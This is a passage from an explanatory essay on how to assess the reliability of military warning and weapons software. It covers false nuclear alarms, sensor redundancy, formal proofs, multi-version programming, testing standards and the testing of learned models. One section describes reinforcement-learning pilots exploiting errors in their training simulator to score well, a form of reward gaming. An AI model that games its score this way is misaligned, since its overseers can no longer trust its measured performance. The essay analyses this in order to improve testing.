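Much less documentation is public for the 1983 Soviet alarm than for the American ones, and the usual account depends largely on what Stanislav Petrov and a retired general said years later. In that account, the computers showed one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators reportedly blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the reported fix was to compare the data with data from a satellite in a different orbit. It remains uncertain exactly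 how long the alarm lasted and whether there was a wider military response.

Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but his first reason was an assumption that an American attack would begin with many missiles. An attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders would have looked much the same on his screen.

1983 was also a more dangerous time than 1979 or 1980. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that year. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a 1990 American review, which concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983. Someone who shared the Soviet officials' fears would have thought an attack more likely to begin with, and could reasonably have given the same report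 of five launches more weight.

### Hawaii, 2018

On 13 January 2018, phones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that included the words "this is not a drill". No sensor had detected a missile. An officer at the state's emergency management agency had sent a real alert during a drill held around a shift change.

The drill message included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". In a written statement reported by Maui Now (2018), the officer said he heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believed the attack was real. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, was not sure in its preliminary findings that his account was true, according to Next TV's *FCC*.

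One person could send a missile alert to all of Hawaii. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018), says that Hawaii's emergency management agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert. Hawaii's own investigation also blamed weak management controls and poor software design, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

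Hawaii's false missile alert took longer to correct than any of the American military false alarms. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) says the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. The agency had no plan for correcting a false alert. People who checked their phones against television would have seen the same warning on both, because both carried the same officer's message.

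An expert quoted in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* considered Hawaii's false missile alert less dangerous than the Cold War alarms because it did not reach the military chain of command. The state suspended its drills and began requiring two people to activate and verify any alert, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The second person helps most if they check the source of the message, because two officers who hear the same confusing recording can misunderstand it in the same way.

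### Tests that cause alarms

The alarms of November 1979, 6 June 1980 and January 2018 all arose from tests or drills. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two smaller alarms that also did. On 5 March 1980, the computer of a new radar that was not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. The next day, a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real data because a switch was set wrongly.

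Brown told Carter in November that a new rule eliminated the possibility of another such incident. The rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. Test data got through anyway less than four months later. Because everyone involved on 6 March knew about the test, they recognised the error at once. No forces reacted on either day.

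Testing on a separate copy is safer, but the copy may differ from the live system in ways that matter, and testing it does not check the live communication lines or the crews on duty, which need some tests of their own. Clear labels on test data, advance notice and a rehearsed way to cancel an alert make those tests less dangerous.

### When two sensors are independent

A heat-sensing satellite and a radar detect different physical effects, so American designers used each to check the other. Two detectors' false alarms are independent if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. The table continues the invented example with a second detector, which also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and misses one attack in 100. The percentages show the chance that an attack is under way.

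| What the detectors report | Peacetime (attack chance of one in a million a day) | Crisis (one in 1,000 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| First detector alone gives an alarm, with no second detector to consult | 1% | 91% |
| Both give an alarm, and their false alarms are independent | 99% | 99.999% |
| Both give an alarm, but 1% of the first detector's false alarms also trigger the second | 50% | 99.9% |
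| First gives an alarm, second detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

Agreement between independent detectors raises the peacetime figure from 1% to 99%. If only one false alarm in 100 has a cause that affects both, the figure falls to 50%. So the value of a second sensor depends heavily on rare shared causes, which are hard to measure because they are rare. (The same problem arises with common-cause failure in redundant software.)

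Sensors that use different physics can still be affected by a shared fault further along the chain. In 1980 the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all the main command posts, but data from every other sensor, including the northern radars that would track Soviet intercontinental missiles, reached SAC and the Pentagon only through NORAD. A fault at NORAD could therefore distort the radar evidence of an intercontinental missile attack, and SAC could have checked that evidence only against the satellite data.

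Direct connections do not help if the false data enter at the sensor. In the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the errors arose in NORAD's equipment, so the direct data stayed correct. In the two March incidents, one error arose at a radar and the other at a satellite ground station. If both sites had been in service and the mistakes had happened together, two different kinds of sensor could have reported missiles at the same time.

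Independent sensors can all correctly detect a missile that is not part of an attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the Soviet Union made 50 to 60 test launches a year. On 15 March 1980 it fired four submarine-launched missiles in training, and the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). More sensors would only have confirmed that the missiles were real. Officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, when they determined that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

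That solution required time. A satellite detects a launch almost at once, and the northern radars detect an intercontinental missile several minutes later, which leaves part of its 30-minute flight for a decision. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves much less time. On 3 October 1979, a falling piece of an old rocket registered on radar as a missile launched off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, received the call at 4 a.m. and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

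Requiring two sensors to agree also makes it easier to miss a real attack, since an enemy who disables one sensor can prevent confirmation. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors early in an attack.

### Did the safeguards work?

Officials thought the warning system as a whole had worked during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in 1979 that "the systems worked as designed". Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 the electronics had produced false information but people had judged it correctly. They concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The first response by Strategic Air Command was also limited. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from being destroyed on the ground, but sending it to attack would have required many more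 decisions by senior leaders.

According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic. He argued that officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations had been worse. He also argued that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape lets an organisation avoid examining its design. NORAD had asked for a test computer before the alarm of November 1979, which supports that point.

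Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and questioned whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began during the false one. Frequent false alarms make that harder. Brown told Carter that he was determined to keep false alarms from leading officers to ignore a real one.

The false alarms that ended safely are weak evidence that future ones will too. By the rule for failure-free tests, if five threat assessment conferences passed without disaster, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a conference leads to disaster is 45%. Using all 147 possible threats lowers the bound to about 2%, but most of those were much easier to dismiss. Both figures also hold only if future alarms resemble past ones, which came in peacetime, with working sensors and data that soon looked wrong. There is only a little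 evidence from worse conditions. The National Security Archive mentions false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Petrov's alarm came at a tense time.

Officials were therefore right about the alarms they had dealt with, but Sagan's doubts apply to alarms during a crisis, which matter most. A crisis weakens each of the checks. In the invented example, an alarm that the second detector does not confirm has a 0.01% chance of being a real attack in peacetime, but a 9% chance in a crisis. Waiting for more evidence would also seem more dangerous in a crisis.

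An adversary may also see the response to a false alarm. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might respond with their own alert and start a chain reaction. A defence official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

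## Evidence from proof, redundancy and development records

Tests and past alarms are usually small samples of how the software behaves. An evaluator who needs to support a stronger claim can also examine the program itself, consider whether a second system would catch its mistakes, and review how its developers worked.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The specification is a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof.

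Suppose an air defence program gives each new track a number and stores the latest number in 16 bits. After 65,535 the counter would return to zero, and a new missile would get an old track's number. The specification says that this must never happen, so the programmers start the counter at 0 and set a limit. When a new track arrives and the counter is below 60,000, the program adds one and gives the track that number. Otherwise it ignores the track.

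The proof has three steps:

1. At the start the counter is 0, which is no more than 60,000.
2. Suppose the counter is no more than 60,000 when a track arrives. If it is below 60,000, adding one takes it to 60,000 at most. If it is exactly 60,000, the program leaves it alone.
3. So the counter never passes 60,000, however many tracks arrive, and it cannot overflow.

A proof can cover battles of every length, which no number of tests could do, but it shows only that the software meets its specification. For example, suppose the software has a counter that can record at most 60,000 tracks. If 500 new tracks arrive every hour, the counter reaches its limit after 120 hours, and the software ignores every new missile from then on. The proof is still correct, because the specification does not require the software to track every missile.

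If the engineers add that requirement, the proof works only if they also add an assumption. For example, they might assume that at most 500 new tracks appear an hour and that the crew restarts the computer, which resets the counter, at least every 100 hours. That gives at most 50,000 tracks between restarts. The proof now depends on a stated limit on running time, which Patriot's users did not have at Dhahran. The proof cannot show whether a crew under attack will restart the computer.

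### seL4 and the hacked helicopter

The best-known proof of a working program covers seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel shares out a computer's memory and processor time and keeps other programs apart. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code and took about 22 person-years to verify. The first kernel verified this way had only about 300 lines of machine language.

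The seL4 proofs show that the C code meets its specification and, on some processors, that the compiled program does too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists their assumptions. The hardware has to work as the model predicts. On ARM processors, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code have to be correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code lie outside the proof. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The project argues that such a list is an advantage because people can check a few specific points by hand instead of thousands of lines of code, which is a good argument as long as somebody does check them.

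DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried similar methods on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a team of professional hackers first took over an ordinary quadcopter in flight. The hackers made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

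Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved three main properties:

- The software is memory safe, which rules out many common attacks.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually affects the motors.

The hackers had six weeks with the new version, with access to all the source code and design documents, and could not break in. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a harder test on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The hackers started with control of its camera software and tried to reach the rest of the system. They failed, and a second attempt with the helicopter in flight and two test pilots aboard also failed.

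The failed attacks alone would be limited evidence, because a more skilled team might have succeeded. The proofs make this evidence much stronger by explaining why the attacks failed. But the programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks. Fisher and her co-authors point out that jamming can still stop messages from arriving. The proofs also concern break-ins, so they would not show that an armed version of the helicopter could recognise its target.

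### What cheaper proof changes

At a rate of 22 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a program of 10 million lines would take about 25,000 person-years, so engineers had good reason to think proof was impractical for large systems. Since then, AI has made proofs much less work to write.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude, working with a partner called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input and then proved it, sometimes after fixing bugs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test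 Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs show that none of the 239 test programs they cover crashes, misuses memory or fails a built-in check on any input under 64 megabytes. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor. A library could still return a wrong answer without crashing, or crash when a program uses it in a way that the tests do not.

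A second project is more relevant to air defence software, which does many things at once. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel that runs on several processor cores. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days, including time spent developing the method, and found 11 bugs in xv6. It also found a bug in the formal model of the processor, and the proof would otherwise have relied on that model being correct.

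If both researchers worked full time, the xv6 proof took a little over half a person-year, compared with 22 person-years for a kernel of similar size. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things. The agents also needed a lot of direction, and the researchers' prompts were about three times as long as their paper. At the xv6 rate, proving 10 million lines would take fewer than 1,000 person-years, although the effort would probably grow faster than the program's size.

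It is no longer safe to dismiss proof as too expensive, at least for the critical parts of a weapon's software. But cheaper proof does not answer Parnas's objection about the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models.

Software that has been proved correct can still have bugs outside the proof. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an attack on a compression program whose developers had proved that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. In 105 million test runs, an AI agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs the proof didn't cover. One let an attacker stall the program, which no specification ruled out, and the other was in supporting software that the proof assumed to be correct. In a dispute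 over a verified cryptography library, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that the library's specification described a different function from the official standard, and that the developers had set the proof checker to accept the relevant step without proof. Symbolic Software is a party to that dispute, but its example shows why an assessor should ask which steps the checker verified.

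The xv6 proof shows that the system never produces a wrong output, but not that it produces any output at all. A missile battery could satisfy a specification of that kind, such as "never fire at a friendly aircraft", by never firing. A useful specification must also require the battery to fire when it should, which is much harder to write down because it depends on recognising a real missile.

### Programs written by separate teams

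N-version programming guards against mistakes in a single program by having several teams write their own versions and choosing the output by vote. It works well if different teams make different mistakes, and the Eastport panel wanted researchers to study whether they do.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this idea. Its example was a missile defence program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, without discussing them with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th version that had already passed several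 million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more versions failed together. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

The shared mistakes mostly came from misunderstanding the problem. For instance, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction, at an angle of zero, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four other programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities,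 so common teaching at one of them cannot explain the result.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the programs were small class projects, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The 200 tests were used only to decide which programs entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the critics' main experiment had tested whether programs failed independently. It had counted identical faults, but different faults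 can make two programs fail on the same case.

The reply is convincing on the main point. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used a process close to the one the critics recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that failures were not independent, and one of the critics took part. The objection about size is fairer, because no version in the 1986 experiment had much more than 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs.

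Voting still helped a lot. On average, one version failed in 0.07% of cases and a group of three in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the group's rate would have been roughly 0.0001%. Several versions are therefore worth having, but multiplying their separate failure rates does not give their combined failure rate.

AI has also made extra versions cheap to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them again. But if one AI model writes all the versions, it could repeat the same misunderstanding in each.

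### What a shared fault costs

A two-channel design has two complete systems, either of which can do the job. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

If a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both channels, and the rest are independent, the shared causes defeat both on 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 of demands. The independent failures coincide on 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081 of demands. In total, both channels fail on about 0.0001008 of demands, or one in 9,920.

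| Share of each channel's failures that defeat both | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 demand in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,920 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, adding a third channel with the same weakness would reduce the chance of failure only from one in 9,920 to one in 10,000. Making the channels more different would help far more.

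Multiplying the two channels' failure rates is attractive because it requires far fewer tests. Each channel needs 2,995 failure-free tests to support a claim of one failure in 1,000, whereas testing the pair directly for one joint failure in a million would take about three million. But multiplying the rates assumes that the channels fail independently, which the extra tests would have checked.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much a voting system's estimated chance of failure depends on the assumption that its software versions fail independently. In their example, three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from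 zero to about one in 100.

As with two warning sensors, requiring both channels to agree before a weapon fires prevents some wrongful shots but lets more missiles through.

### A small channel that may be perfect

Sizewell B backs up its complex computer system with much simpler hardware. Software designers can similarly pair a large program with a small one that does only the critical task. A few hundred lines of code are much easier to read, test thoroughly and prove correct than a million.

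Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, explain a further advantage, which Littlewood had worked out with John Rushby. The small program may be simple enough to be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. The assessor then asks how likely it is to contain any fault, instead of how often it fails.

As an invented example, suppose an air defence program wrongly selects one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a target. Before each launch, a small program checks whether the target is inside a corridor reserved for returning aircraft, and blocks the shot if it is. The assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that the small program has a fault. Without a fault, it blocks every wrong shot in the corridor. The worst case is that a faulty version fails whenever the large program does, so the risk to an aircraft in the corridor is at most 0.02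 × 0.001, or one in 50,000.

This multiplication is valid because whether the small program has a fault does not change from one aircraft to the next. The calculation already assumes the worst about how often the two programs fail together, so nobody has to estimate it. The 2% is still a judgement, and someone who is too optimistic about one program may well be too optimistic about the other.

The check also protects an enemy missile that flies along the corridor. If the crew loads yesterday's corridors, even a perfect program will compare the target with the wrong map. If both programs take the aircraft's position from the same faulty track, both will be wrong. Burns and Littlewood give a similar warning about control systems that have to act before a deadline. If the specified deadline is too late for safety, the system can fail even when both channels meet it.

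### Standards and development records

Development standards set out how engineers should work, and DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, is a strict example. For software whose failure could cause a crash, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. The tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For a rule that fires only if a target is hostile and within range, three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. With ten conditions joined in the same way, testing 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations is enough.

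Such tests are good at finding errors in existing code but less good at detecting that code is missing. If a programmer forgot that three points in a line can form an angle of 180 degrees, the program will have no condition for that case, so a test suite can cover every condition in the program without trying it.

Other standards require more work when a failure would be more dangerous. MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, requires the most analysis and testing when software could cause a catastrophe and no one could intervene. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, also links its recommended methods to numerical targets. For equipment that acts on demand, the strictest target is a failure probability between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Developers who follow the methods still need separate evidence that the system meets its target.

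Airliner software has a very good record, which is some evidence for these standards, but how many failures they prevent is hard to show. Airliner manufacturers all follow much the same process, so there is no comparison group. They also employ experienced engineers, reuse designs that have flown for years and correct faults found in service, and the effect of the standards is hard to separate from the effects of these practices. A new missile defence system would lack at least the years of service.

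Development records are more useful when they give specific information about the product. A certificate that a review took place is weak evidence, but a list of the faults the review found, with dates and corrections, shows an assessor whether serious faults were still turning up at the end and which ones remain. The same records can show how many earlier versions failed their tests before one passed. Developers' confidence is a poor substitute for these records. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programmers' estimates of their own programs' reliability ranged from 75% to 100%, while every program succeeded in more than 99% of cases. Most of the estimates were too low, but an assessor could not have known that from the estimates alone.

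### Combining the evidence

The conservative Bayesian method is one way to combine this evidence with test results. In the earlier example, a 50% chance that the software had no fault that mattered gave a limit of 0.43% after 64 passes. If a proof and good development records justify raising that chance to 90%, the same tests give a limit of about 0.06%. Starting from 50%, reaching that limit would take about 460 tests, a large difference for a programme with few live tests.

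The 90% has to include confidence in the specification. An assessor who is certain that the code meets its specification but only 70% sure that the specification is right for a real battle gets a limit of about 0.21%. Even this limit assumes that the tests could expose a wrong specification. If the testers use the same specification to decide what counts as a pass, they may record a missed missile as correct behaviour.

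Tests and proofs can each provide some evidence that the other doesn't. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof did not show that xv6 produces any output, but running it did. A hardware-in-the-loop test can check assumptions about the equipment that a proof depends on. A proof can rule out failures under rare combinations of inputs that the tests would probably never reach.

All of these methods can miss the same mistake in the requirements. In the track-counter example, suppose everyone believes that a battle lasts less than a day. The proof that the counter never overflows is correct. A second team works from the same specification, and its program also stops at 60,000 tracks. Reviewers trace the limit to a written requirement, and simulated battles of 12 hours never reach it. If a real battle lasts longer than expected, both programs stop accepting new missiles on the fifth day, even though all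 the evidence looked good.

One remedy is to have separate groups write the specification as well as the program, and then compare the specifications. Knight and Leveson describe a project that found specification faults this way before anyone had written the programs. They also mention a project in which one person wrote three specifications in three different languages. That approach is much less likely to catch the person's mistaken beliefs. At least one group should include people who have operated the system and know how long it runs in practice.

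## Testing autonomous weapons and learned software

Comparing specifications works only when people can write them. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a missile launcher in a photograph, because nobody can list every pattern of pixels that shows one. In machine learning, developers instead give a program thousands of labelled photographs, and the program adjusts itself until its answers mostly match the labels. Militaries use machine learning to recognise targets and steer drones, and in 2026 the United States used language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, to help choose targets in Iran.

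### What changes when software learns its behaviour

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI that follows hand-written rules as ordinary software. A learned model is harder to test because its behaviour depends on parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that interprets images may have hundreds of millions of them, and they generally have no simple meaning. A reviewer in 2003 could have read Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and seen that they were too broad, but a learned model has no such criteria to read.

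Labelled examples therefore have to serve as the specification, and a program can classify them correctly for the wrong reason. If most of the photographs of launchers come from one muddy training ground, the program may learn to recognise mud instead of launchers. It will then score well on test images from the same place.

Tiny changes to an input can also change the answer. A very simple recogniser might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It then adds up the results and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. If an enemy raises the brightness by 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 wherever the weight is negative, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. This changes the answer for any image that scored between −1 and 0, yet a person would hardly see the difference. The enemy would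 need to know the weights to do this. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01, so random testing would rarely reveal the weakness. Many real models have the same problem, though they are more complicated.

Engineers can often argue that an update to ordinary software left the critical parts alone, because it changed only particular lines, but retraining a model can change every parameter. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E issued for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that separate training runs on the same data can produce different models. Suppose the old version of an image recogniser gets 200 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new version gets 150 wrong. If they share only 60 errors, the new version fails on 90 images that the old one handled correctly, and a report that gives only the two totals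 would not show this.

### Distribution shift and a misleading 98%

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a learned system and the data it receives in use. When only the mix of conditions changes, as in the earlier jamming example, testers can recalculate the overall failure rate. They cannot do this when a drone encounters something absent from the training and test data, such as a new kind of camouflage, because nobody has measured the failure rate for it.

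In this invented example, a drone's image-recognition software has to tell missile launchers from civilian trucks. Testers show it 5,000 images of each, and it labels 98% of them correctly. Only 200 of the images contain snow. The software labels nearly all trucks with snow on their roofs as launchers, because the snow resembles the white netting over a camouflaged launcher.

| | Launchers labelled correctly | Trucks labelled correctly | All vehicles |
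|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | 4,849 of 4,900 | 4,849 of 4,900 | 99% |
| Snow | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 51% |
| All images | 4,949 of 5,000 | 4,851 of 5,000 | 98% |

In a winter campaign, the drone flies over 20 launchers and 980 trucks in snow. The recogniser finds all 20 launchers, but it also labels about 960 of the trucks as launchers. Only 2% of the vehicles it labels as launchers really are launchers, compared with 97% in the test.

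Snow causes most of that drop, but the test would have been misleading even for a summer campaign. Half the vehicles in the test images were launchers, a far larger share than in real traffic. With 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles and no snow, the recogniser would correctly identify about 20 launchers and mistake about 10 trucks for launchers, so about a third of its reported targets would be trucks.

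As with crossing missile tracks, deliberate tests find the fault faster than random ones. Snow-covered trucks make up 1% of the images, so a random set of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. Testers who suspect snow need only three or four images of such trucks to find the fault. They can examine the snow images separately only if somebody recorded the weather with each image, which is one reason the manual calls for recording the context in which data were collected.

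The quickest fix is to ban the drone from flying armed missions in snow. Training the recogniser on more snowy images may be better, but the testers would then have to repeat the tests without snow too.

Maven, an American system that analyses images and helps plan strikes, once showed a similar pattern. Air Force Times cites 2024 figures in which Maven was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In adverse conditions, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The software has changed a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its current accuracy.

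### How a learner exploits its simulator

Some software learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of choices, receives a score and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. A program learning to fly a fighter may need millions of practice fights, so it has to train in a simulator.

A program trained in a simulator cannot distinguish a good tactic from one that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. If the simulated aircraft loses too little speed in tight turns, the program will learn to turn tightly all the time. The same tactic would leave a real aircraft slow and easy to shoot down.

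Simulator errors do more harm when software is trained in the simulator, because training favours tactics that the simulator overrates. Suppose training compares 1,000 tactics, each of which would win half its real fights. The simulator's estimate of each win rate is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the tactic that looks best will appear to win about 66% of its fights. If training compares a million such tactics, the one that looks best will appear to win about 74%, but it will still win only half its real fights. More training in the same simulator can therefore widen the gap between simulated and real performance. In practice some tactics really are better than others, so part of the improvement is usually genuine.

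A simulator may be accurate enough for its accredited purpose of testing a finished program and still be unsuitable for training one. Developers can reduce the problem by varying the simulated physics from one practice fight to the next, so that a tactic that depends on one error in the simulator stops working. Testers can also try the trained program in a simulator that another team built. This will expose many false successes, though not those that depend on a mistake both teams made.

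### A test procedure

The usual methods fit together in roughly this order:

1. Define the intended conditions. The developers and users list the targets, terrain, weather and enemy countermeasures that the weapon should handle, and what it should do if it meets anything else. In the example, they would have to decide whether the drone may operate in snow.
2. Sample scenarios from those conditions. DOT&E's manual describes separate data for training the model, for tuning it and for tests that developers and testers share. It also requires an independent test set, which the developers never see. This set includes unfamiliar examples and misleading inputs, and it grows over time.
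3. Search for failures. Testers change scenarios step by step to make the software do worse. The manual also mentions differential testing, in which testers give two programs the same input and investigate any disagreement. A search that finds nothing does not give a failure rate, because its scenarios are not a random sample.
4. Estimate how often the failures matter. Suppose the recogniser fails on 60% of scenes that combine haze, low sun and trees in front of the vehicle. If these occur in 5%, 10% and 20% of scenes, independently, all three coincide in 0.1% of scenes and add only 0.06 percentage points to the failure rate. In a northern forest in winter the shares might be 30%, 50% and 60%, and the same weakness would add 5.4 points.
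5. Move to real hardware and live trials. Engineers often have to compress a model to fit the computer on a drone, which can change its answers. In early trials, a small, thoroughly checked conventional program can take control whenever the learned software goes outside set limits on height, speed or distance.
6. Test with operators. Testers measure how often people catch the software's mistakes when they are tired or have little time, and whether people and software together do better than either alone.
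7. Monitor the system in use. Nobody knows the right answer for every vehicle in a war, but a sudden change in the software's output is still a warning. In the example, the recogniser reports 3% of vehicles as launchers without snow and 98% with it. An automatic check could stop the drone long before anyone had inspected the trucks.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from an operator.

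Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three have to approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed vehicles, provided they target objects and not people. This exemption probably covers the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis when they engage missiles.

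The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, but it requires an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Arms Control Association points out that it also does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive some of the senior reviews. A modified weapon needs new approvals if changes to its algorithms or mission take it beyond what officials previously approved. Retraining may change what the weapon does without changing the algorithm on paper, so someone has to judge whether the change is large enough to require new approvals.

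The 2025 guidebook, written for engineers who do developmental testing, says traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and can change with small changes in the input. It recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing testable requirements, and using formal methods alongside physical trials. A formal proof might show, for instance, that no brightness change below a certain size alters the answer for a particular image, but it would not show that the answer was right. A later companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026), covers systems that act with little or no human involvement.

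DOT&E's manual sets mandatory procedures for the later operational tests, including those of missile defence. Testers must judge the model as part of the complete weapon and with its crew, in addition to any tests of the model alone. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for them mature. The guidebook also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. The most detailed official guidance therefore covers image recognisers and similar models, although the Pentagon is already using language models in war.

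Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that a Barrier Removal Board can now waive testing requirements that are not set by statute. All these documents are department policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of each.

### AI pilots in a real fighter

The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. DARPA used it to test whether AI pilots that had learned in a simulator could fly a real fighter. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme went from simulated dogfights to real flight in less than three years. Developers loaded their software into the aircraft in early December 2022, and it made several flights within days.

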